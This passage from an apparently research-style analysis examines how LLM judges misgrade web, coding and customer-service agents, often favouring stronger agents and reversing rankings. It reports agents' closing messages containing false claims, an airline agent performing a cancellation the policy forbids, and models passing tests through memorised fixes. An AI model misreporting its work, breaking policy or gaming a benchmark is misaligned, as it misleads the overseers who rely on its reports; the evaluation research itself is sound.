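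Eight of the 10 comparisons with a detectable excess involved Llama, and the other two were among the 45 comparisons without it. When comparing Claude with Llama, five evaluators had a detectable excess, which widened Claude's lead by 7.5 to 12.2 points compared with a judge of the same accuracy and equal error rates. Most of the detectable distortion on AgentRewardBench therefore involves Llama, which was also the weakest agent and the only one that couldn't see images.

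A developer choosing between these agents would seldom have been badly misled by the evaluators. Li compared the decision supported by each evaluator's verdicts with the one supported by the expert labels, counting a difference between agents as real only if its 95% interval excluded zero. The two decisions differed in 29 of the 90 comparisons. In 27 of those, only the expert labels showed a clear difference between the agents, and in the other two, only the evaluator's verdicts did. No evaluator clearly favored an agent that the experts had clearly found to be worse.

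Simulated judges with no agent-dependent error would have disagreed with the experts more often than the actual judges did, in about half of the comparisons. Judge error usually shrinks the measured gaps between agents, which makes real gaps harder to detect, but here the judges were also more lenient with the better agents, which widened the gaps again. The two errors partly canceled, which helps with ranking these four agents but not with estimating the size of the difference. The judges' 95% intervals contained the experts' difference in only 76.7% of comparisons.

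Four of the 90 comparisons reversed the experts' order, counting reversals whether or not they were statistically significant. The hand-written rules produced one, ranking Qwen above GPT-4o although the experts had GPT-4o nine points ahead. Versions of a GPT-4o-mini judge produced the other three, ranking GPT-4o above Claude although the experts had Claude 1.7 points ahead.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reports the same change of winner from a different calculation. Huang left out VisualWebArena, which Llama never attempted, and gave equal weight to AssistantBench, WebArena and the two WorkArena benchmarks combined as one. Claude came first by the experts' labels, with 30.0% to GPT-4o's 27.6%, but GPT-4o came first by the GPT-4o-mini judge's labels. The expert scores were close to a tie, with largely overlapping 95% intervals of 25.0% to 35.6%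 for Claude and 22.0% to 33.5% for GPT-4o. Huang and Li used the same released verdicts, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than further evidence.

### Correcting one agent with another's error rates

Transported calibration raised the average comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points when Li tried it on every ordered pair of agents. It did worse than the raw verdicts in 58.3% of the 180 cases.

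Some of that could have been magnified sampling noise. But in simulations where the judges' errors depended only on the task, the correction reduced the average error by a mean of 15%. For the real evaluators it raised the error by 55%, more than in any simulation. So although few individual comparisons showed a detectable difference in error rates, the differences together were large enough to make borrowing those rates a bad idea. The size of the harm is less certain, because one of Li's two intervals for the ratio of the errors runs from 1.11 to 2.11, while the other runs from 0.98 to 1.98 and so just includes 1, which would mean no harm.

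One of Huang's results seems to contradict this. Huang fitted a statistical model on three agents to estimate how often a verdict on each benchmark corresponded to real success, then used it to predict the success of the fourth agent's trajectories. Huang repeated this with each of the four agents held out, once for the GPT-4o-mini judge and once for the hand-written rules. In all eight cases the predictions had a lower Brier loss than the raw verdicts. The average improvement was 0.052 for the judge and 0.037 for the rules.

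Brier loss is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over trajectories. A raw verdict amounts to a prediction of 0% or 100%, so every mistake has a squared error of 1. Replacing the verdict with a moderate probability makes these errors much smaller, which can lower the loss even when the probability is wrong for the agent in question.

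Suppose 70% of the passed trajectories in the calibration data were real successes. The model predicts 0.7 for every pass. If one new agent's passes are right 80% of the time, the average loss on them falls from 0.20 to 0.17. If another agent's passes are right only 60% of the time, the average loss falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The predictions improve for both agents, but they are the same for both, so they don't reflect the 20-point difference in how often the two agents' passes are right.

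The correction in Li's analysis also magnifies differences between agents' judged success rates, including false ones, while predicting success from the verdict usually shrinks them, because it pulls the estimates toward what was typical of the calibration agents. Huang's result is a good reason to use borrowed calibration to decide how much to trust a single verdict, for instance when selecting trajectories as training data, but it does not show that the same calibration can determine which of two agents is better. Huang limits the claim to these four agents and these tasks, and says that new models or new kinds of failure would need their own evaluation.

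### Long trajectories

Trajectory length may well differ between agents and affect the judge. Ameur and colleagues cite figures from an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench that divided the trajectories into thirds by length. The longest third included trajectories that had reached the step limit.

| Judge | True acceptance rate, shortest third | True acceptance rate, longest third |
|---|---|---|
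| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

AER is an older judge design that reads the agent's thoughts and actions along with the final state of the page. It recognized more than four in five of the successful short runs but fewer than one in five of the successful long ones. Such a judge would miss many of the successes of an agent that takes longer routes to its goals. The same analysis corrected each agent's success rate using the judge's error rates on the other agents, and the resulting biases ranged from +9.7 to −18.6 points.

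Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they say the figures do not show that length alone is the cause. Long successful trajectories may come from harder tasks, or the agent may have wandered and left a confusing record. The researchers have planned but not yet run an experiment that would show judges the same trajectories in different forms.

A second set of human-graded trajectories suggests that the judge's design also matters. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They ran six agents and had at least two people label each trajectory, with a third settling disagreements. One of the agents, OpenAI's Operator, often produced more than 100 screenshots per attempt. On its trajectories, two older judges agreed with the human labels less as the number of steps grew. One judge used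 only the last screenshot and so missed what had happened before, while the other received every screenshot, which was more than it could handle.

Xue and colleagues built a judge, WebJudge, to avoid both problems. It first lists the task's requirements, then scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the important ones, and then decides from those screenshots and the list of actions. Its agreement with the human labels stayed relatively high even at 80 steps. WebJudge also ignores the agent's reasoning and closing message, because the closing message often contained false claims.

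### Six agents on live websites

Xue and colleagues report how often WebJudge agreed with the human labels for each agent, and these figures are enough to work out the false acceptance rates. For Operator, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, 18.2% of verdicts were wrong. The judged success rate was 10.5 points too high, so wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections by that amount. Wrong passes must then make up about 14.4% of all trajectories. Operator failed 38.7% of its tasks, which gives a false acceptance rate of 37%. The same calculation for the other agents, and for WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, gives:

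| Agent | Human-labeled success | Agreement (GPT-4o) | False acceptance (GPT-4o) | False acceptance (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 81.8% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 79.1% | 28% | 10% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 86.7% | 16% | 10% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 81.4% | 21% | 5% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 86.3% | 14% | 6% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 86.0% | 14% | 9% |

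With GPT-4o, the two strongest agents had much higher false acceptance rates than the others. This difference is not visible in the agreement figures. WebJudge agreed with the human labels about equally often on Operator and Browser Use, but it passed 37% of Operator's failures and 21% of Browser Use's. Operator has fewer failures, so a high false acceptance rate adds fewer errors to its total.

With o4-mini, the rates were much lower. Operator still had the highest rate, but Claude Computer Use 3.7 had the same rate as SeeAct, which succeeded about half as often.

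These rates do not control for the task. Operator solved 83.1% of the easy tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 90.4%, so most of their failures were on medium and hard tasks, and task mix alone could explain their higher rates. Online-Mind2Web therefore adds two more agents with convincing failures, but it does not show whether the agents or the tasks made those failures convincing.

WebJudge exaggerated the gap between the top two agents with both underlying models. The human labels put Operator 5.0 points ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7, while WebJudge put it 12.1 points ahead with GPT-4o and 11.0 points ahead with o4-mini. Switching from GPT-4o to o4-mini more than halved WebJudge's false acceptance rate for Operator but barely reduced the exaggeration, partly because the o4-mini version recognized 84% of Operator's successes but only 76% of Claude's.

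Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, using the same version of GPT-4o as the earlier judge that had placed Qwen above the GPT-4o agent on WebArena. This time the order was right. WebJudge overrated Qwen by 11.6 points, compared with 19.3 for the earlier judge, and Llama by 7.9, compared with 5.2. It underrated Claude by 2.5. This is closer to what equal error rates would produce, which is overrating weak agents and underrating strong ones. Withholding the agent's reasoning from the judge may have helped, but WebJudge also handles the task and the screenshots differently, and this comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes.

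## Coding agents graded by tests

Among four web agents, judges were more lenient with stronger ones, but four agents were too few to establish the pattern. Li then predicted the same pattern for 35 coding agents and recorded the prediction before reading any verdict on their patches.

All 35 agents use mini-SWE-agent, a setup in which the language model works only through a command line. They differ mainly in the underlying model, its reasoning effort and the release of mini-SWE-agent. Li began with 48 leaderboard entries and kept those that had a recorded result for all 500 issues, a total within a point of the published score, and public patches for at least 95% of the sampled issues. Li drew the sample of 250 issues at random within each repository. An agent resolves an issue if its patch passes the tests. The weakest agent resolved 20.0% of the sampled issues, and the strongest resolved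 77.6%.

The three judges had to predict the test results by reading the issue and the patch. They were told to pass the patch if it fixed the problem as the maintainers would expect, passed the tests for that issue and broke nothing else. They did not see the tests, the agent's name, its steps or its closing message, and they could not run code.

### How many failures the judges pass

| Judge | False acceptance, median agent | False acceptance, lowest to highest agent | True acceptance, median agent |
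|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 77.8% |

Two of the judges passed about two-thirds of the typical agent's failed patches. The web judges passed at most about a quarter of failures, even on tasks that other agents had solved. A judge that cannot run the code can only read the patch, and a patch can read well but still miss a case that the tests cover.

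The share of failures that a judge passes varies widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three judges, passes 2% of one agent's failures and 69% of another's. The figures for the strongest agents are less certain because those agents fail the fewest issues (the best one failed about 56 of the 250), but neither chance nor task mix can explain the whole range. For every judge in Li's name-shuffling test, the real verdicts varied more between agents than any of the 9,999 shuffles did.

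### Stronger agents' failures pass more often

The same-task contrast shows which agents benefit. Suppose 12 agents fail an issue, and the judge passes agent A's patch and four of the other 11. A's figure for that issue is 1 − 4/11, or +64 points. On a second issue that A fails, the judge rejects A's patch and passes three of the ten other agents that fail it, so A's figure is −30 points. A's contrast for failures is the unweighted average over all the issues it fails, which would be +17 points if these were the only two.

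Li calculates an agent's success contrast in the same way as its failure contrast. The Youden contrast is the success contrast minus the failure contrast. It is positive when the judge separates the agent's successes from its failures better than it does for other agents on the same issues, and negative when it does so worse.

As predicted, the failure contrast rose with the agent's resolve rate. The rank correlation was 0.827 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.764 for GPT-5 mini and 0.865 for GPT-6 Sol, with an average of 0.819. Failure contrasts were 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half, depending on the judge. So when a strong agent and a weak one both fail the same issue, the judge is much more likely to pass the strong agent's patch.

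The judges also passed a larger share of the stronger agents' successes, which did not happen with web agents. But the share of failures they passed rose faster, so the Youden contrast fell as ability rose (average correlation −0.747). The judges are therefore worse at telling good patches from bad ones when the agent is stronger, which is when developers most need them to do it well.

To test whether task mix alone could produce this pattern, Li recalculated the correlations after shuffling each judge's verdicts among patches with the same issue and test result. Over 200 shuffles, the correlations averaged −0.001 for the failure contrast and +0.004 for the Youden contrast, and none came close to the real values. Li added this check after seeing the results, but it makes task mix an unlikely explanation.

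Excluding the 271 empty patches that agents submitted weakens the correlations slightly, to +0.777 and −0.694. These patches could also have contributed to the pattern, because they all failed the tests and the judges rejected them all. An agent that often gave up would therefore look as if the judges were strict with it.

The judges saw so little that only a few causes are possible. A confident closing message cannot have misled them, because they never received it (and when Li added the message in a separate experiment, false acceptance did not rise on average). Either the stronger agents' failed patches contain something that makes them look right, or the tests are wrong about some of those patches. The data do not show what that something might be. Stronger agents also tend to be newer, and they could differ from weaker ones in how much code they change, how they comment it, or how closely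 it resembles what the judge would have written.

### Eight more agents on the same issues

All 35 agents use mini-SWE-agent, so the pattern might have been peculiar to that setup. Li later added eight OpenHands entries, which help to check this because the same three judges graded their patches with the same instructions. Complete verdicts were available for 1,981 patches. The entries resolved between 50% and 73% of the issues.

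On average, resolve rate had a correlation of +0.944 with the failure contrast and −0.937 with the Youden contrast. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight resolve rates to the eight agents, only 4 gave a correlation with the failure contrast at least this strong in either direction, and only 16 did so for the Youden contrast. Leaving out any one agent barely changed the result. The four stronger agents had failure contrasts 18 to 28 points above those of the four weaker ones.

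This makes it unlikely that mini-SWE-agent is responsible. It does not show that the pattern would appear on other tasks, because the OpenHands results use the same 250 issues. If some of those issues have vague descriptions or faulty tests, these results are affected too. The eight entries also differ in model, date and computing budget, and one is labeled as a 30-billion-parameter model although a file inside it names a 480-billion-parameter one. The entries support a link between success and leniency but do not show that ability causes the leniency.

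### A prediction that failed

Based on the web results, Li also recorded in advance a second prediction that judges would more often pass a failed patch when many other agents had solved the issue. The prediction was wrong, as false acceptance fell by 48 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol between issues that no other agent solved and issues that all of them solved. Adjusting for the agent and the repository roughly halved these changes, but all three remained clearly below zero.

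This result is easy to explain after the fact. An agent that fails an issue nearly every other agent solves may have made an obvious mistake, whereas a hard issue may depend on a detail that both the agent and the judge overlook. The earlier idea that failures on solvable tasks are near misses, and so more convincing, was just as plausible before Li tested it on code.

For coding agents, task mix and same-task leniency both raise the false acceptance rate of strong agents. Strong agents mostly fail issues that few others solve, where the judges pass more failures regardless of the agent. On the same issue, the judges also pass strong agents' failed patches more often than weaker agents'. The overall false acceptance rate therefore correlates with ability at 0.85 to 0.90, even more strongly than the failure contrast does. Among web agents, one of the two effects ran in the opposite direction,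 so they partly canceled.

### Old versions against new versions

Despite these large differences, all three judges rank the 35 agents much as the tests do, with Kendall rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. Ignoring ties, each judge agrees with the tests on which agent is better in 86% to 90% of pairs. Leniency toward stronger agents exaggerates the gaps between agents more than it reverses them, as the arithmetic of unequal errors implies.

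Developers usually need a finer comparison. Li chose 20 pairs of neighboring releases, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, before collecting any verdicts. Twelve pairs differ in the model, and the rest differ in reasoning effort, the release of mini-SWE-agent, both of these, or the model's size or specialization. The newer version is clearly better on the tests in nine pairs, meaning that the 95% interval for the gap lies above zero. It is unclear from the tests which version is better in the other eleven.

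Three judges and 20 pairs give 60 comparisons. After a correction for multiple tests, 32 of them had a detectable agent-dependent part of the judged gap, meaning the part that ordinary shrinking does not explain. Simulated judges whose errors depended only on the issue produced fewer than one such result per 60 comparisons. The other 28 comparisons are not evidence of equal treatment, because for a typical pair the agent-dependent part would have to be about 8.4 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, even without that correction.

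| Judge | Pairs with a detectable agent-dependent part | Decisions that differ from the tests | Average error, raw verdicts | Average error, old version's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The raw errors look modest because two larger errors partly offset each other. The newer version led by about six points on average according to the tests. Ordinary shrinking alone would have reduced that lead by about four points. The agent-dependent part added 6.8 points (95% interval 5.8 to 7.7), so the judged gaps were 2.8 points too wide on average. In the worst comparison, the judged gap was off by 11.6 points.

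A judge's verdicts showed a clear improvement eight times when the test results did not. The most striking case compares two configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the later of which used high reasoning effort and a newer release of mini-SWE-agent. The later configuration did 0.4 points worse on the tests, with an interval from 5.2 points worse to 4.4 points better. GPT-5 mini rated it 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol rated it 9.6 points better, both with intervals above zero. The underlying model and the resolve rate were practically the same, so a link between the judges' error rates and the agent's ability cannot explain the difference. Something else about the patches must have changed with the settings, unless the tests missed a real improvement.

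All three judges found an improvement of 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. The tests showed an improvement of only 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9. The newer version may well be better, since the tests also slightly favored it in six of the eight cases, but the judges' verdicts made a doubtful improvement look established.

Test results often can't settle such comparisons either. Huang compared the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, using all 500 issues. Of the 45 possible pairs, 39 were either too close to separate with a 95% interval or less than two points apart. After an adjustment for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. A judge's confident choice between close versions may therefore go beyond what the benchmark can support.

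In the remaining three disagreements, the tests detected an improvement that a judge missed. The total is 11 disagreements in 60 comparisons, or 18.3%. As with the web agents, Li's simulated judges with no agent-dependent error disagreed with the reference labels more often, in 32.7% of comparisons, because shrinking the measured improvements is enough to hide many real ones. If J is 0.3, a true improvement of 12 points is measured as less than four, which is too small to detect with 250 issues. The real judges still detect most such improvements because they favor the newer version, which is usually better.

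This accuracy is fragile because it depends on the judges leaning toward the version that happens to be better. A developer also wants to know when a new version is worse, but none of the 20 pairs contains a clear decline. They therefore don't show whether the judges would become stricter with a weaker release or still favor the newer one and hide the decline.

### Calibrating on the old version

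Correcting the new version's judged rate with the old version's error rates made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases. The average error after correction, 19.5 points, was larger than nearly all real differences between versions.

The damage is so large because the correction divides the agent-dependent part by the old version's J. The median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, depending on the judge. Dividing an agent-dependent part of 6.8 points by 0.38 gives 18 points, and dividing it by 0.19 gives 36. In 35% of cases the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%, so Li trimmed it back to the possible range.

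Magnified sampling noise accounts for only part of the increase. After correction, the simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent had, on average, about 1.7 times the original error. The real judges had 5.2 times the original error, more than in any of the 200 simulations. The factor of 5.2 is imprecise. When Li resampled the issues to estimate its uncertainty, Li had to discard a quarter of the samples because they gave at least one old version a J of zero or less, which makes the correction meaningless.

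Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, with its average error rising only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the 7,648 patches that all four judges graded. Claude must therefore have had a smaller agent-dependent part, a higher J or both. It still treated agents differently on the same issues, and it disagreed with the tests' decision in six of the 20 pairs, more than any other judge did on the same patches. These figures are provisional because of the outage that cut Claude off, but they are a reason not to assume that a fivefold increase is typical of every judge.

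### Whether the tests mislabel strong agents' patches

The most serious objection to all of these results is that they treat the tests as correct, when the tests may be wrong about strong agents in particular. Suppose an issue has a test that rejects some valid solutions. A strong agent submits a working fix that fails this test, and a weak agent submits a broken fix that also fails. A judge that correctly passes the first and rejects the second will appear to favor the strong agent's failures. Comparing agents on the same issue or shuffling their names does not solve this problem, because both methods assume the test labels are correct.

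OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue never requested.

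Strong agents' failures are concentrated on hard issues like these. Flawed tests could therefore also help explain why judges approve more failed patches on issues that few agents solve, since some patches that fail the tests would be correct.

It is less clear that the flaws hurt strong agents more than weak ones on the same issue. OpenAI found that three frontier models had learned some of the issues and their official fixes during training. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that it existed. A model with such knowledge can pass a flawed test that a better programmer without that knowledge would fail. The judges may have seen the official fixes too, and if so, they could be less accurate on private code than on these issues.

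Li tested the objection with a fifth model, GPT-5.5, as an adjudicator. It saw the issue, the maintainers' fix, their changes to the tests and the agent's patch, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. Li gave it 489 patches. The selection was designed to include, for each agent, up to five patches that failed the tests but that at least two of the three judges accepted.

The adjudicator considered 41 of these 175 accepted failures (23.4%) correct. In 18 of the 41, it attributed the failure to tests that were more specific than the issue. When the tests and all three judges agreed that a patch had failed, the adjudicator disagreed in only 2 of 69 cases. So a substantial minority of the apparent false acceptances may be due to mistakes in the tests.

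Li found no concentration of wrong labels among strong agents. The correlation between an agent's resolve rate and the share of its accepted failures that the adjudicator disputed was −0.003. The judges pass about half of all failures, so an error rate of 23% among those would mean that roughly 12 failures in every 100 carry the wrong label. If all 12 had belonged to the stronger half of the agents, they could have accounted for much of the 21-to-26-point difference. When Li adjusted every agent's false acceptance rate for the disputed labels, the rates fell by two to four points on average and still rose with ability almost as steeply as before.

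Five patches per agent is a small sample, and the adjudicator is another language model that may share the judges' weaknesses. However, if polished patches misled it in the same way, it would have disputed more of the strong agents' labels, and no such trend appeared. A more serious problem is that an adjudicator shown the official fix may reject valid solutions that differ from it. If strong agents find more of these solutions, the check would miss the errors it was meant to detect. The adjustment also applies to overall false acceptance rates, not to the same-task contrasts that support the main finding.

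Software maintainers have checked only a few patches that failed the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories reviewed patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a patch worth accepting for only one issue.

This is more reassuring about the tests than OpenAI's audit, but the two are hard to compare. OpenAI deliberately chose issues that its model often failed. The maintainers could reject a working patch for poor style, and they accepted only 68% of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years before. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, considers the sample too small to estimate how often the tests reject good patches from each model.

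The main finding is that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their own decisions. Their objections ranged from poor style to failure to fix the issue at all. Similarly, Li's adjudicator sided with the judges on 86 of the 175 patches that passed the tests but that most of the judges had rejected. The judges' true acceptance rates are therefore probably better than they look. In METR's data, the quality of passing patches also varied by model, with GPT-5's code noticeably weaker than that of Anthropic's models, so errors in the labels for successes may also depend on the agent.

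The question remains open for Li's patches until the two human reviewers return their verdicts. Based on the available evidence, bad tests are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but they could explain part of it.

### Human labels and the opposite direction

An earlier comparison of coding agents did have human labels, and the judge's errors were in the opposite direction. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images at a given resolution in a given folder. They ran MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands on these tasks. Three experts independently graded every requirement, then debated their disagreements until they agreed.

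An ordinary language-model judge, without access to the recorded trajectories, graded the same work. The published agreement rates make it possible to estimate its error rates, in the same way as for the six web agents on live sites:

| System | Requirements met, experts | Requirements met, judge | True acceptance | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 19.4% | 58% | 8% |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 12.6% | 25% | 2% |
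| OpenHands | 42.9% | 11.5% | 17% | 7% |

MetaGPT scored highest by the judge's verdicts but lowest by the experts', by more than 20 points. The reversal came almost entirely from successes the judge missed, rather than from false acceptances. The judge recognized more than half of MetaGPT's successes but only a quarter of GPT-Pilot's and a sixth of OpenHands', so the better systems got no credit for most of their successes.

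The overall agreement rates were also misleading. The judge agreed with the experts on 84% of MetaGPT's requirements and 60% of OpenHands'. Zhuge and colleagues explain that MetaGPT meets so few requirements that a judge can reach high agreement by marking most of them unmet.

The reversal disappeared when the same kind of judge also had the recorded trajectories. It judged that MetaGPT had met 28.7% of the requirements, GPT-Pilot 38.8% and OpenHands 43.2%. Like the experts, it ranked MetaGPT last. Its ranking differed from theirs only in the order of GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, which the experts had scored two points apart. Even without the trajectories, a more elaborate judge that could find and open the relevant files itself ranked all three in the same order as the experts.

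The judge's error rate may have differed between the systems because they produced different amounts of material. MetaGPT saved less than one code file per task on average, compared with 2.5 for OpenHands and 3.8 for GPT-Pilot, and the ordinary judge could not pick out the files relevant to each requirement. Zhuge and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. All three systems ran on GPT-4o, so the differences in the judge's errors must come from the software around the model and from how much of its output the judge could find.

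## Customer-service agents graded by database records

In the DevAI comparison, the judge missed most of the better systems' successes, so it ranked the weakest system first. A similar reversal occurs among customer-service agents, and their transcripts suggest a specific cause.

Because tau-bench's reward depends on the final state of the database, an agent cannot earn it just by telling the customer that everything is done. But the reward does not reflect how the agent reached that state, including whether it followed the company's rules.

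Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, produced 1,240 conversations on Li's 155 tau-bench tasks (47 airline and 108 retail). The four judges graded every conversation, for a total of 4,960 verdicts. By the database reward, Claude succeeded on 44.7% of airline attempts and 71.1% of retail attempts, and GPT-4o succeeded on 42.6% and 62.0%.

The judges differed widely in strictness. GPT-5 mini passed 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol passed 7%, but it also rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell between the two.

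All four judges also had different error rates for the two agents on the same tasks. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the Claude agent's failures more often than the GPT-4o agent's, by 19.3, 16.6 and 22.8 percentage points respectively. GPT-6 Sol's errors favored the GPT-4o agent. It passed the Claude agent's successes 22.8 points less often than the GPT-4o agent's, and passed the GPT-4o agent's failures 4.7 points more often than the Claude agent's.

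These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A judge that misreads one attempt at a task may well misread the other three, so the 4,960 verdicts provide less evidence than 4,960 independent ones would. Li's main test allowed for this by treating each task as a single unit, and still found agent-dependent error for every judge (p at most 0.0015 after correction for multiple tests).

The cause is harder to establish with only two agents. Claude was the stronger agent, so the three lenient judges fit the pattern among coding agents, but any other difference between Claude and GPT-4o could explain their leniency equally well. Bias toward a judge's own model family explains only half of the results. Claude Opus 5.5 favored Claude and GPT-6 Sol favored GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, favored Claude.

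### The retail reversal

In retail, GPT-4o's database reward is 9.0 points lower than Claude's (95% interval 2.5 to 16.0). Three judges also rate GPT-4o lower but overstate the gap, with estimates from 11.3 to 21.1 points. GPT-6 Sol rates GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude (interval 11.8 to 24.1). A developer who relied on GPT-6 Sol would have chosen the agent with the lower reward, and the confidence interval would have supported that choice because it excludes zero.

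Equal error rates for both agents cannot produce this result. GPT-6 Sol's Youden index in retail was only 0.11 for the two agents together, so equal error rates would have shrunk GPT-4o's nine-point deficit to about one point without reversing it. Unequal error rates therefore moved the comparison by almost 19 points. Because the judge was so weak, a shift of about one point would have been enough to reverse the order.

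Most of the shift comes from successful conversations that the judge rejected. Across both domains, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's 391 successful conversations (90%) and 236 of GPT-4o's 348 (68%). GPT-4o succeeded on 62% of its retail attempts, so its 22-point advantage on successes gives it about 14 points overall. Its 4.7-point advantage on failures gives it less than two. These figures are rough because the error rates combine the two domains.

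The error was milder on the airline tasks. GPT-4o was 2.1 points behind by the reward, but the interval ran from 11.7 points behind to 8.0 ahead, so the reward did not establish which agent was better. Claude Opus 5.5's grades put GPT-4o 12.2 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Li detected an agent-dependent part of the judge's error in six of the eight combinations of judge and domain.

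### A rule about turns

After seeing the reversal, Li looked for its cause in the conversations and in the reasons GPT-6 Sol gave for its verdicts. The tau-bench policies have a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation. In successful retail conversations, Claude broke it in an average of 7.4 turns, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o, which never broke it in 57% of them. Breaking the rule does not affect the reward, because it leaves the database in the same state.

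GPT-6 Sol, however, cited the rule in about 111 (31.7%) of its 350 rejections of Claude's successes and in none of its 236 rejections of GPT-4o's. If it had passed those 111 conversations, it would have rejected 61% of Claude's successes, less than the 68% of GPT-4o's that it rejected. The rule is therefore enough to explain the whole difference between the two agents' rejection rates on successes, provided that it decided the verdict each time it was cited.

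That condition is uncertain because Li identified the citations by searching for keywords, a rationale may list several faults, and the reason a language model states may not be what produced its verdict. A direct test would remove the offending text from Claude's turns and have the judge regrade the conversations. Still, Li counted the violations in the conversations themselves, so the difference in the agents' habits does not depend on anything the judge wrote.

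Transported calibration would also fail if GPT-6 Sol rejects many of Claude's successes for something GPT-4o seldom does, because error rates measured on GPT-4o could not correct Claude's score. Li corrected each agent's score with error rates measured on the other, for every judge and domain, and the comparison became worse in all 16 cases. The average error rose about fourfold, to 28 points for airline and 46 for retail.

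Li trimmed corrected success rates that fell below 0% or above 100%, which happened in 75% of the retail cases. Without this trimming, the errors would have been larger. For example, dividing GPT-6 Sol's 19-point shift in retail by its J of 0.11 gives a rough estimate of over 170 points of error. Some of the error is magnified sampling noise, but its share is unknown here because Li's simulated judges assume one attempt per task and could not serve as a comparison.

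### Error or stricter standard

Li instructed the judges to pass a conversation only if the agent had made the right changes to the database, given the customer the right information and "followed the policy". The policy includes the turn rule, so GPT-6 Sol had a reason to reject conversations that broke it. The reward was a more lenient standard than these instructions.

If the reference labels applied the rule strictly, a conversation would count as a success only if it earned the reward and no turn combined a tool call with a reply. Every Claude conversation would then fail. GPT-4o would keep 57% of its successes, lowering its success rate from 62.0% to about 35%.

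| Standard or judge | GPT-4o's retail success rate minus Claude's |
|---|---|
| Database reward | −9.0 points |
| GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 | −11.3 to −21.1 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | +17.8 points |
| Database reward plus the turn rule | about +35 points |

By this strict standard, GPT-6 Sol ranked the agents correctly and the other three judges reversed the order. All four had the same policy and instructions.

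GPT-6 Sol's verdicts match neither standard well. It passed 41 of Claude's successful conversations, even though all 41 broke the rule. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successes, although 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations broke it at least once. It seems to detect a fault only when the fault keeps recurring.

Li concludes that the judge was wrong as a stand-in for the published reward but may have been right about compliance with the policy, and that developers must choose which standard to use before they calibrate a judge. A retailer might reasonably care more about whether refunds reach customers than about how the agent arranges its turns, but rules such as obtaining consent before charging a card are the reason to have a policy.

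*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how far such standards can diverge. Im ran 2,160 conversations on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench and scored each with the benchmark's own database check, a language-model judge, the same judge given the policy document, and a simple rule. The rule compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. Two people also labeled 120 of the conversations, judging separately whether the agent completed the task, complied with the policy, and was right to change the database or leave it alone.

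The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it graded them twice, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2%. A judge's consistency is therefore little evidence that its verdicts measure what the developer intends.

In one example, a customer asks an airline agent for a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The judge passes the conversation, but the database check fails it because the reservation should still exist. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on how much information it had. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations, much as GPT-6 Sol did in Li's data.

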